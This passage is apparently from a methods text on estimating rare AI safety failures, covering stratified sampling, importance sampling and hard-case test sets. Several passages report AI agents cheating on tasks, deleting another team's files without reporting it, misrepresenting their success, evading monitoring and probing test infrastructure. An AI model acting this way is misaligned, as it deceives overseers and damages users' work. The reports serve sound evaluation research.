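With this allocation, the standard error is the total in the fourth column divided by the square root of the sample size, which is 0.01209 ÷ 100, or about 0.012 percentage points. A uniform random sample of 10,000 has a standard error of 0.022 points, and matching 0.012 with uniform sampling would take about 33,000 conversations. Nearly all of the gain comes from oversampling, since stratifying but keeping each stratum at its natural share lowers the standard error only to 0.021 points.

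Four fifths of the prompts go to the ordinary conversations, the stratum with the lowest failure rate, because each failure sampled there stands for 121 in the population and the developer should expect to find only 0.8 of them. Whether the sample contains none, one or two of these failures changes the estimate more than anything that happens in the other strata. The estimate is still imprecise, since two standard errors come to half of the prevalence. Sorting the ordinary conversations better, so that the few dangerous ones end up in a smaller stratum, would help more than adjusting the numbers further.

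One of Neyman's two warnings about unequal allocation came from a study of Polish workers, who made up 60% of some census districts and only 5% of others. He objected to leaving out the 5% districts because they might contain as many workers in total as the 60% districts, living in quite different family conditions. Similarly, the ordinary stratum in the chatbot example has a failure rate of only 0.01% but produces 20% of all failures.

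The other warning was that a wrong allocation can be worse than a proportional one. Suppose the developer decides that ordinary conversations hardly matter and tests only 1,000 of them, plus 4,500 from each of the other strata. The standard error rises to 0.031 points, higher than it would be without stratification.

Neyman allocation requires the developer to know the standard deviations before running the test. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (De Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a theoretical ideal because an auditor who knew the standard deviations could work out the answer directly. But a rough guess gets most of the benefit. If the developer guesses the ordinary failure rate at four times its true value, or at a quarter of it, the standard error grows by only about 4%.

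Developers usually estimate a stratum's standard deviation from a pilot, a small first sample used only to plan the main one. Pilots work badly for very rare failures. A pilot of 300 ordinary conversations would almost certainly contain none, so the estimated standard deviation would be zero and the stratum would get no prompts. Walenz and colleagues therefore set a minimum sample size for every stratum, even one whose estimated standard deviation is close to zero.

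### One sample for prevalence and for the mitigation's effect

Neyman allocation is best only for estimating the prevalence. If the developer wants to know how much the mitigation lowers the high-risk failure rate, only high-risk prompts provide any information, so the best design uses only those. The table compares five ways to allocate 10,000 prompts per model. The last column gives the standard error of the mitigation's estimated effect on high-risk conversations when each model answers its own sample. The true effect is 15 percentage points.

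| Design | Ordinary | Borderline | High-risk | Standard error of prevalence before the mitigation (points) | Standard error of high-risk effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 9,800 | 190 | 10 | 0.022 | 14.4 |
| Neyman allocation | 8,105 | 1,564 | 331 | 0.012 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 7,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 0.012 | 1.4 |
| Equal thirds | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 0.017 | 0.8 |
| High-risk only | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | No estimate | 0.5 |

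The compromise design is the most attractive because it nearly halves the error in the estimated effect while increasing the standard error of prevalence by only 2.5%. It uses every high-risk conversation from the month's million. Precision changes little near the optimal allocation, so a developer can usually move several hundred prompts toward the risky strata without losing much precision. The equal-thirds design is simple and still estimates both prevalence and the effect more precisely than a uniform sample, provided the developer applies the weights. But it needs more than three months of conversations to find enough high-risk ones, and the high-risk-only design needs ten months.

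Whichever of these samples the developer uses, they should measure the mitigation's effect inside the high-risk stratum, because dilution still affects the difference between two overall prevalence estimates. Under Neyman allocation, that difference has a standard error of 0.017 points, which is larger than the true fall of 0.015 points. In the high-risk stratum of the same two samples, prevalence falls by 15 points, with a standard error of 2.5 points.

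If both models answer the same prompts, Neyman's rule still applies, but it uses the standard deviation of the change in outcome. This is close to zero in strata where the mitigation does nothing, so under the rule almost every prompt should go to the strata where it acts. A developer who is unsure where the mitigation acts should keep a substantial number of ordinary prompts, because of the side effects discussed earlier.

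Audits for discrimination need a different design. De Vos and colleagues study auditors who query a company's model and measure the difference between two groups' approval rates. Both groups' rates affect that difference equally, even if one group is far smaller, so using the same number of queries for each is often sensible.

### Sampling by a continuous risk score

Three strata describe risk only coarsely. If a developer has a classifier that scores each conversation by how likely it is to lead to a failure, they can make the chance of selection rise smoothly with the score. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Physicists used it by 1950 to simulate nuclear shielding, where the event of interest is also very rare.

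Each time the developer draws a conversation, let q be its chance of coming up and p its share of real use. The estimate is the average over all draws of

outcome × p ÷ q

which is Hansen and Hurwitz's estimator under another name. If the developer could draw only conversations that fail, each in proportion to p, every draw would give the same value and the estimate would have no error. Doing so would require knowing every failure in advance, however, and then there would be nothing left to estimate.

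Liu, in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, works out the best achievable version for measuring banned videos on YouTube. Let g be the expected risk, meaning the share of conversations with a given score that fail. The part of the variance that depends on the design is the sum of g × p² ÷ q over all conversations. By the same reasoning as before, the best design makes g × p² ÷ q² equal everywhere, so that

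q is proportional to p × √g

The chance of selection should therefore be proportional to the square root of the expected risk. In the chatbot example, a high-risk conversation is 2,000 times as likely to fail as an ordinary one, but the developer should sample it only about 45 times as often.

Sampling in direct proportion to risk is a natural mistake, since it estimates the prevalence no more precisely than uniform sampling does. It would give about 2,000 ordinary, 3,900 borderline and 4,100 high-risk conversations, with about 860 failures instead of the uniform sample's five, but the standard error would be 0.022 points for both. The developer gains precision about the risky conversations and loses as much on the ordinary ones. Sampling in proportion to the square root of risk lies midway between these two designs.

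The square-root rule and Neyman's rule nearly agree when failures are rare, since √(g(1 − g)) is then almost the same as √g. They differ where failure is likely, because Neyman's rule samples most heavily at a failure rate of 50% and less above it. A conversation that is almost certain to fail gives the developer little information. Liu recommends post-stratification, which estimates the failure rate within each score group and then weights it by the group's true share. Neyman's rule is the right one for that method.

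Post-stratification also works better when grades are missing. Suppose reviewers grade the highest-scoring conversations first, and the developer computes the result before they finish. The ungraded conversations mostly have low scores, so dividing the weighted failures by the number graded so far gives a biased answer. Computing a separate failure rate for each score group avoids this as long as, within each group, the ungraded conversations are no more likely to be failures than the graded ones. If failures take longer to grade, neither method helps, and Liu advises waiting until few grades are missing.

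A classifier's score is rarely a true probability. Developers often train classifiers on data with extra harmful examples, and the scores then overstate the risk in real traffic. Liu converts scores to failure rates using past graded samples, either by fitting a smooth curve or by grouping scores into a few ranges. Each range should contain enough failures to estimate a rate. Liu cites William Cochran's recommendation of no more than six or seven strata, which here are the score ranges. Liu adds that broad ranges also help because fewer items move between them when developers retrain the classifier.

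### What a poor risk score costs

Suppose the classifier mistakenly puts half of the high-risk conversations in the ordinary stratum. That stratum's failure rate doubles to about 0.02%, and the standard error of the prevalence rises from 0.012 to 0.016 percentage points. The estimate is still right on average because the developer also samples the ordinary stratum, but the misclassified conversations are now rarer in the sample and carry larger weights.

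Walenz and colleagues take advantage of this. They study databases where checking whether an item qualifies is slow or resource-intensive, and they train a lightweight classifier to predict the answer. Counting the items the classifier accepts can give a badly wrong total if it makes more errors in one direction than in the other. Their preferred method uses the classifier's scores only to rank the items, then divides the ranked list into strata and samples from each. This method performed well even with poor classifiers.

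Medical researchers use the same approach to test models that infer diseases from health records. Gronsbell, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Evaluation of Prediction Rules in Semi-Supervised Settings under Stratified Sampling*, explain that experts must read a patient's chart to confirm a diagnosis, so researchers studying a rare disease may oversample patients with a relevant billing code. The codes are unreliable as diagnoses. At one hospital group, only 56% of patients with at least three codes for rheumatoid arthritis had the disease. But the codes still help researchers choose which charts to read, and weighting each chart by one over its sampling rate gives correct error rates for the whole patient population.

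This protection is lost if the score reduces some conversations' chance of selection to zero. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce infinite variance. The variance is finite for a finite log, but a failure with a tiny chance of selection has an enormous weight, so one such case can dominate the estimate.

Liu describes how this can happen unintentionally. If past samples contain no failures in a low range of scores, the estimated risk there is zero, and the square-root rule assigns the range no samples. The next round then finds no failures there either, so the mistake is never corrected. Users who want to evade a classifier worsen the problem, because they have a reason to write messages that score low.

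A defensive mixture prevents this by drawing part of the sample from all conversations at random:

Chance of selection = λ × (chance under uniform sampling) + (1 − λ) × (chance under the risk-based design)

With λ = 0.2, the developer draws 2,000 of the 10,000 conversations uniformly from all traffic and the other 8,000 by risk. Every conversation then has at least a fifth of the chance of being selected that it would have under uniform sampling, so no weight exceeds five times the uniform weight. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proves that the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of a uniform sample, or five times in this case, however poor the risk-based design is. Hesterberg generally uses values of λ between 0.1 and 0.5, with larger values when the risk score is doubtful or the sample must serve many purposes.

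If the developer wrongly assigns zero risk to the whole ordinary stratum, a sample drawn without a mixture contains no ordinary conversations. The estimate misses 98 failures per million, and nothing in the data reveals the error. With λ = 0.2, the sample contains about 1,960 ordinary conversations. The standard error is 0.022 points, no better than for a uniform sample, but the estimate is unbiased and the developer can correct the mistake in the next sample.

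Mixtures also protect other estimates made from the same sample. In one of Hesterberg's examples, a design that reduced the variance of a rare-event probability 37-fold increased the variance of an ordinary average 1,433-fold. Drawing a tenth of the sample from the original distribution kept nearly all of the reduction and, in simulations, left the average with about four times the squared error of simple random sampling. A safety tester who samples by a self-harm score faces the same problem if someone later uses the sample to estimate how often the chatbot gives bad medical advice, because many of those failures may have low self-harm scores and therefore large weights.

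### Effective sample size

Evaluators often summarize the cost of unequal weights as an effective sample size, the number of uniformly sampled cases that would give the same precision. The common formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

Effective sample size = actual sample size ÷ (1 + relative variance of the weights)

The relative variance is the variance of the weights divided by the square of their average. Based on the standard error, the 10,000 prompts in the chatbot's Neyman allocation give as much precision as about 33,000 uniformly sampled ones. The formula gives an effective sample size of about 8,400, which would wrongly imply that oversampling reduced precision.

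*An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting* (Spencer, 2000) explains that Kish's formula assumes the chance of selection is unrelated to the outcome. Oversampling by risk violates that assumption because the developer samples heavily where failures are likely. Spencer derives a correction for such cases, but with only a few strata it is simpler to use the variance formula and compare the result with a uniform sample.

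Kish's figure is useful for outcomes unrelated to risk. If the developer used the same sample to estimate the share of conversations written in French, and French was equally common in every stratum, the 10,000 prompts would give about as precise an estimate as a simple random sample of 8,400. Both figures are correct for the same sample, so an effective sample size means little unless the evaluator says which quantity it refers to.

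### A design procedure

1. Define the quantity. State the target behavior, the unit and the period, then decide whether the test is for prevalence, for the mitigation's effect or for both. Set the precision in advance as well. To estimate the chatbot's prevalence with a margin of error of 20% of its value, the developer would need roughly 200,000 random conversations, or about 60,000 under Neyman allocation.

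2. List the population. The list is usually a log of conversations from the chosen period. Anything missing from it, such as deleted chats, has no chance of selection, so the result applies only to the traffic on the list.

3. Form the strata, using only information that is available before the tested model answers. If scoring the whole log is too expensive, score a random part of it. The statistician W. Edwards Deming described this plan in *Some Stratified Sampling Plans in Replicated Designs* (1959): draw a large preliminary sample, classify only that, then thin each stratum to the size that Neyman's rule requires. To find 331 high-risk conversations, the chatbot's developer would have to classify about 331,000. Using them to estimate the strata's shares as well would add less than 1% to the variance.

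4. Run a pilot. A few hundred prompts are enough for the high-risk stratum and give a rough figure for the borderline one. For the ordinary stratum, borrow a rate from an earlier model or an earlier month, and never enter zero.

5. Allocate the prompts by Neyman's rule, set a minimum for every stratum, and then move prompts toward the strata where the mitigation should act. Draw at random within each stratum and store every conversation's chance of selection with it, because nobody can reconstruct the weights later without it.

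6. Grade the responses without telling the graders which stratum or which version of the model each one came from. A grader who knows that a conversation is high-risk may judge the reply more harshly. Record which responses have no grade, and check whether they are concentrated in one stratum.

7. Weight the results. Multiply each stratum's failure rate by its true share of use, taking the rate from the number of responses graded. Compute the standard error from the stratum results too, with the precautions for small counts that a later section describes.

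8. Report each stratum's failure rate, sample size and share of use beside the total. Readers can then see that the ordinary rate rests on a single failure among 8,105 conversations, while the high-risk rate rests on 66 among 331. They can also recalculate the prevalence for a different mix of users.

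## Test sets made of selected hard cases

AI companies publish many results from hard-case sets, but they often don't draw the prompts at random from a risk stratum. OpenAI, for example, picks conversations of a kind its models have handled badly. Each conversation's chance of selection is unknown, so weighting can't turn the score into a prevalence. The score can still show whether a new version of a model behaves better than the old one, if the old version fails often enough and the choice of prompts favors neither version.

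### From near-perfect scores to harder tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that recent models scored close to 100% on the company's standard test of disallowed content, such as hateful text or advice on committing crimes. OpenAI concluded that the test was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. It planned to stop publishing the results and instead report results on a harder set called Production Benchmarks.

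Production Benchmarks is a set of conversations with several rounds of messages, in multiple languages. OpenAI built it around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. On this set, the fast version of GPT-5 did significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on requests about illegal activity, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. Such differences would be hard to see on a test set where both models score 99%.

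OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports test results from before and after an October 2025 update meant to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. On a self-harm test that combines images and text, the model passed 99.4% of cases both before and after the update. This test was saturated and couldn't have shown an improvement of more than 0.6 percentage points. On the harder Production Benchmarks, the model's score rose from 87.4% to 93.3% in conversations about self-harm intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% in those about self-harm instructions.

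In April 2026, OpenAI published Production Benchmarks scores for GPT-5.5 and several earlier models. Each score is the percentage of responses that did not break the company's policy.

| Category | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illegal behavior | 95.5% | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Nonviolent illegal behavior | 99.0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Harassment | 70.6% | 79.0% | 82.2% |
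| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Hate | 80.8% | 94.3% | 86.8% |
| Self-harm | 92.6% | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| Violence | 80.0% | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Sexual content | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6% | 96.6% | 94.1% |

OpenAI warns that error rates on its Production Benchmarks "are not representative of average production traffic." The warning is necessary because the name suggests the opposite, as did the GPT-5 card's description of the conversations as "representative of production data". The GPT-5.5 card more accurately calls them representative of *challenging* examples from that data.

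Most of the declines from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 are not statistically significant, and OpenAI traced the lower hate score to a grading problem that a later section covers. Parts of this harder set are now also nearly saturated. GPT-5.4 had no failures on extremism or nonviolent illegal behavior. A saturated category can still reveal a decline, so it is worth keeping to check that a new model hasn't lost an old protection.

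OpenAI has also replaced its test of known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. GPT-5's reasoning version passed at least 99.5% of that test. Before releasing GPT-5.4, the company switched to conversations in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies. It also added mental health and emotional reliance tests with simulated users, partly because models were already scoring near the maximum on earlier tests in such areas.

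Anthropic's recent models also leave little room for improvement on simple requests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as its predecessor on safety tests and maintained a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests. Anthropic had added longer conversations to its tests for Claude Sonnet 5, released a month earlier, to keep up with changes in how people try to misuse the models.

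### Gray Swan's cheating scenarios

Developers' own tests differ too much for their results to be compared easily. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which runs the same tests on models from many developers. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) cheat on ordinary work. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

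*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 software environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
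|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Whether a test is saturated therefore depends on the model as well as the prompts. A developer could easily measure the effect of a new anti-cheating mitigation on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheats in most runs, but even a perfect mitigation would improve GPT-6.2 Astra's score by only 0.8 points.

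The large gaps in the table are far more reliable than the small ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. The average weights every scenario equally, however often agents encounter it, so it does not estimate how often users' agents cheat.

Some misbehavior by agents is common enough to measure without a hard-case set. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 2,300 random sessions per version to detect that a mitigation had halved either behavior. The conversations that OpenAI's October 2025 update targeted are much rarer.

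### One update measured three ways

That update targeted three kinds of conversation: those in which a user shows signs of psychosis or mania, those about self-harm or suicide, and those in which a user seems emotionally reliant on the chatbot. OpenAI measured the results with three methods:

- An automated grader scored the old and new models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. OpenAI selected these for a high likelihood of producing undesired responses.
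- OpenAI estimated how much less often the model failed in relevant conversations in real traffic.
- Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations.

| | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-case set, acceptable responses before | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Hard-case set, acceptable responses after | 92% | 91% | 97% |
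| Hard-case set, fall in failures | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Real traffic, estimated fall in failures | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Clinicians, fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Share of all messages with signs of the problem | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

The third row is calculated from the first two. For psychosis and mania, for example, failures fell from 73% of responses to 8%, a relative reduction of 89%.

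The clinicians found a much smaller improvement, but they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other comparisons use the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on August 15, 2025. If GPT-4o handled these conversations better than the August version did, the improvement over it would be smaller. The clinicians may also have judged responses differently from the automated grader. OpenAI gives no clinician results for the August version, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

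The new model may not account for the whole 65% estimated for self-harm in real traffic, because OpenAI introduced additional safeguards along with it.

Percentage points can also mislead when the starting scores differ. The self-harm score rose by 14 points, largely because the old model already handled most of the self-harm cases, while the psychosis score rose by 65. In real traffic, failures fell by an estimated 65% in both areas. The relative fall in failures is therefore more useful than the point change for comparing tests of different difficulty, although it too depends on the choice of prompts.

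None of these improvements would be visible in an average over all messages. OpenAI doesn't publish the old model's failure rate in real conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, but it is possible to calculate the largest change the update could have made. Suppose the old model failed in every such message, and the 65% fall applied to all of them:

0.01% × 100% × 65% = 0.0065 percentage points

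That is 65 messages per million. If the old model failed in only 10% of these messages, the change would be 6.5 per million. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting the change in random messages would take about 250,000 messages per model in the first case and 2.5 million in the second. On the hard-case set, where failures fell from 73% to 8%, about a dozen conversations per model would be enough.

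The same calculation gives upper limits of 325 messages per million for self-harm and 240 for emotional reliance. Self-harm had the smallest gain on the hard-case sets but may have had the largest reduction in failures overall, because signs of suicidal thinking are five times as common as signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI had earlier measured a different mitigation both offline and in live traffic. It trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, or less prone to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. On a fixed set of conversations resembling real traffic, the fast version of GPT-5 had a sycophancy score 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The two methods gave similar results for sycophancy, but they may not for other behaviors, as discussed in the later section on replayed conversations.

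### Checking that the old model fails

Before using a hard-case set to judge a mitigation, an evaluator should run the model on the set without the mitigation to check that the model fails often enough for the test to detect an improvement. The table shows the earlier formula's results for a mitigation that prevents half of all failures, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

| Failure rate without the mitigation | Failure rate with it | Prompts needed per model |
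|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |

An evaluator who can run only 500 prompts per model therefore needs a test set on which the unmitigated model fails at least about 10% of the time. Testing a mitigation that prevents nearly all failures would take fewer prompts, and testing one that prevents only a tenth would take many more.

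*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions, a total of 1,518 runs, and audited each run for cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The cheating rate was 33.0% without any instruction against it and 8.5% under stricter instructions.

An earlier audit by NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. If the rate in Kouremetis's experiment had been that low, the 506 runs without the instructions would have contained one or two cases of cheating, far too few to show that the instructions helped. Detecting the same proportional fall from 0.3% would have taken about 6,000 runs per condition, compared with about 40 at the rates Kouremetis found.

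When the failure rate is near zero, the grader may be missing failures, so an evaluator should read some of the transcripts before looking for harder prompts. A grader can also miss failures when the kind of failure changes. Under stricter instructions, the models in Kouremetis's experiment shifted from searching the web toward probing the test's own infrastructure, so a grader that looked only for web searches would have overstated the improvement. The average across models also hid the fact that four of them cheated more when told not to.

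A test set can also be too hard. If an attack is so strong that the model fails on every prompt with or without the mitigation, the test can't show a benefit, even if the mitigation works well against weaker attacks. A good set covers a range of difficulty, and the unmitigated model fails on a substantial share of the prompts.

The research organization FAR.AI has argued for publishing test results from both before and after a mitigation is applied. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may appear safe only because it lacks dangerous abilities. A good score with the mitigation in place then reveals little about the mitigation, and the same mitigation might not be enough for a more capable successor. Results from before the mitigation show what the model could do if its safeguards failed, but not how well the safeguards work.

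Bowen and colleagues tested the idea on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions too harmless to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied less than 15% of the time, but o1's refusals mattered much more because it answered at least 70% of the chemistry questions correctly, compared with only 45% for Gemini. GPT-4o knew about as much chemistry as o1 and complied with 50% of the dangerous requests.

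However, the chemistry questions measure ability. To judge a particular mitigation, an evaluator also needs the failure rate on the *same* dangerous requests without it. Outsiders can seldom get this, which is one reason Bowen and colleagues want government agencies to have access to models before mitigation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and approved organizations can apply to use Mythos. A tester with access to both could send them identical prompts and attribute most of the difference in failure rates to Fable's safeguards.

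### Cases chosen because the old model failed

The easiest way to build a test set that the old model often fails is to collect its past failures. Such a set biases the comparison in favor of any new model, including one that is no safer.

Suppose a chatbot developer runs the old model on 1,000 high-risk conversations and keeps the 200 in which it fails. The old model always fails in 100 of the conversations because of a consistent weakness. It has a one-in-nine chance of failing in each of the other 900, which produces the other 100 failures. The developer then tests a new model that also fails in 20% of high-risk conversations, but whose failures are unrelated to the old model's.

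| Answers tested on the 200 selected conversations | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, original answers | 200 | 100% |
| Old model, new answers | 111 | 56% |
| New model | 40 | 20% |

The two models are equally unsafe, but the new model seems to have eliminated 80% of the failures in the old model's original answers. Part of this apparent improvement is regression to the mean, because many of the old model's failures were one-time accidents that it usually wouldn't repeat. Having the old model answer again removes that part of the bias, but the new model still seems to fail 64% less often. The rest of the bias remains because the developer deliberately collected cases that expose the old model's consistent weaknesses, but not the new model's.

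The new model's other 160 failures are among the 800 conversations the developer discarded. If the new model had introduced a serious problem there, this test would not reveal it. Successive models from one company usually share many weaknesses, so the bias is probably smaller in practice than in this example.

OpenAI's October 2025 results may contain some of this bias. For that update, the company created two test sets, on mental health and emotional reliance, using cases that its existing models had handled badly. It then ran the August version on them. Scores rose by 65 and 47 points on these two sets, but by an average of 5 points on the 11 sets that already existed when OpenAI released the August version.

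Most of those 11 sets cover subjects that the update did not target, so we would expect smaller gains on them. Self-harm allows a closer comparison because the update did target it. Failures fell by 44% and 47% on the two older self-harm sets and by 61% on the newer one. Selection bias could explain that difference, but so could different prompts or grading. OpenAI does not specify which models' failures it used, so the size of any bias is unknown.

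OpenAI's factual-accuracy test for GPT-5.5, described earlier, probably favors the newer model too, because users had flagged errors by earlier models in those conversations.

### Choosing cases that favor neither model

Developers can avoid this problem by using past failures to identify dangerous kinds of conversation, then collecting new conversations of those kinds. If the old chatbot often failed when a user mentioned suicide late in a long, friendly exchange, the developer would draw new conversations that fit this description, whether or not any model failed on them. The old chatbot's failure rate would be lower on the new set than on the collected failures, but it would be a fair baseline. Because this is random sampling within a risk stratum, the developer could also weight the results to estimate failure rates in real traffic.

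When there are too few real conversations, experts can write prompts without seeing either model's answers. Another option is to select prompts on which a third model fails. A model from a different company is best, because an older model from the same company probably shares more weaknesses with the version being replaced than with the new one.

The developer must also keep the test conversations out of training. Otherwise the new model may have learned the right answers to those conversations without becoming safer in general. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. Even with separate conversations, the test may not be fully independent of training. OpenAI uses the same detailed guides to teach its models how to respond and to track whether they do, so a model could learn to satisfy the guides in ways that an outside expert would not consider better. Reviews by clinicians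 are therefore valuable, and would be more valuable if they used the same baseline as the automated tests.

Public test sets are independent of both models if neither developer trained on them. However, in *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) find that widely used test sets rely so heavily on alarming words that they may test whether a model recognizes those words more than whether it refuses harmful requests.

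Any fixed set will eventually saturate as models improve. When a developer replaces one, it should run both the old and new models on the new set, as OpenAI did in October 2025, because scores from different sets aren't comparable. It should also choose the new prompts by the same rule as the old ones. If it adds the current model's latest failures each time, every new release will start with an advantage over the one it replaces.

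## How online platforms measure rare harmful content

Social media companies have published estimates of rare harm for longer than chatbot developers have. YouTube's figures go back to the end of 2017. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram measure prevalence as the share of all views that go to content breaking the platform's rules.

### Why platforms count views

The number of posts a platform removes is hard to interpret. Removals of hate speech may rise because users posted more of it, moderators caught more of it, or the company changed its rules (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024, *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*).

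Another common figure is the share of removed posts that the company found before anyone reported them. For hate speech on Facebook, this share rose from 23.6% to more than 97%. But a company that removes 1,000 posts and finds 970 of them itself scores 97% whether it missed 50 others or 50,000. Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, acknowledged in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the figure doesn't measure what the company misses. He added that removals are only part of the company's work, because it also shows a post to fewer people when it suspects a violation but isn't sure.

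Facebook explained in 2019 that it counts views because content does harm by being seen, and a few posts get most of the attention. Suppose 1,000 posts break the rules, one with a million views and the others with ten views each. Removing the other 999 would eliminate 99.9% of the violating posts but only about 1% of the violating views. Facebook therefore samples from views, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to be chosen as a post with one. The estimate includes views from before anyone noticed the post, while it was waiting for review, and after a reviewer wrongly approved it.

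### Published rates

| Platform | Content | Period | Share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | All violations except spam | Late 2017 | 0.63–0.72% |
| YouTube | All violations except spam | Early 2021 | 0.18% |
| YouTube | All violations except spam | Late 2024 | 0.08–0.09% |
| Facebook | Hate speech | 2021 | 0.05% |
| Facebook | Nudity and sexual activity | Late 2025 | 0.10–0.11% |
| Facebook | Nudity and sexual activity | Spring 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
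| Facebook | Violent and graphic content | Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% |
| Facebook | Violent and graphic content | Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
| Instagram | Violent and graphic content | Late 2025 | 0.09–0.10% |
| Instagram | Violent and graphic content | Spring 2026 | 0.14–0.15% |

The YouTube rates for 2017 and 2024 come from Google's *Transparency Report*. That report gives a rate of 0.16% to 0.18% for early 2021, slightly below the 0.18% in a review that Google commissioned that year. The late 2025 and 2026 figures come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The two companies' rates aren't comparable, because YouTube combines nearly all its rules into one figure, while Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports each policy area separately.

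A small percentage of views can still be a large number. At YouTube's late 2024 rates, about 850,000 of every billion views would be of violating videos. When YouTube first published its rate, it declined to say how many times people had watched these videos, according to the NZ Herald.

Meta attributes the 2026 increase in violent content to real-world events. Prevalence can also change because a platform changes its rules or how it measures, even if users see the same things as before. YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, which slightly raised its rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows an apparent increase in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, which the company attributes to better reviewer training and workflows. Meta also said then that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. Part of the later fall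 in nudity on Facebook might therefore reflect the new measurement method, although Meta credits better enforcement.

A chatbot developer who rewrites a policy or replaces a grader has the same problem. The developer can solve it by grading the same sample under both the old and new rules and reporting the difference.

Facebook's hate speech rate is especially hard to compare over time because Meta relaxed its hate speech policies in early 2025 (Engadget, *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*). The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) covers a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that threats against US lawmakers and racist and gendered abuse rose sharply after the change. A Meta spokesman replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025.

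Both could be right. Posts that only the old rules banned no longer count as violations. Comments aimed at lawmakers are also a tiny share of everything people view on Meta's platforms, so even a large increase in threats would barely affect the overall rate.

### How YouTube samples views

*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) explains how YouTube estimates its violative view rate. For the review, Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, interviewed YouTube's staff and read internal documents. He did not have the underlying data or code, and he did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the human reviews.

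YouTube's classifier gives each video a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for videos more likely to break the rules. YouTube uses the scores to sort views into four strata, from lowest to highest risk. A fifth stratum holds views of videos that have no score yet, such as very recent uploads, so that these views can also be sampled.

Each day, YouTube randomly samples views from each stratum, several thousand in total, and trained reviewers judge the videos. YouTube then weights each stratum's violation rate by that stratum's share of all views. Reviewers can consult experienced colleagues and language experts. YouTube waits 14 days after a quarter ends before calculating the rate, to leave time to correct mistakes. YouTube notes that its published margins of error do not account for reviewers' mistakes.

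YouTube also recalculates daily how many views to sample from each stratum, using violation rates from the previous 90 days. If violating videos start getting low scores, the low-risk strata will gradually receive more of the sample. Barnett suggests considering a 30-day average instead, because a 90-day average is slow to reflect a sudden change. A shorter period includes fewer violations, but in the example below the lowest-risk stratum would still supply about 31 in 30 days, which is enough because choosing sample sizes requires only rough rates.

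### Barnett's example

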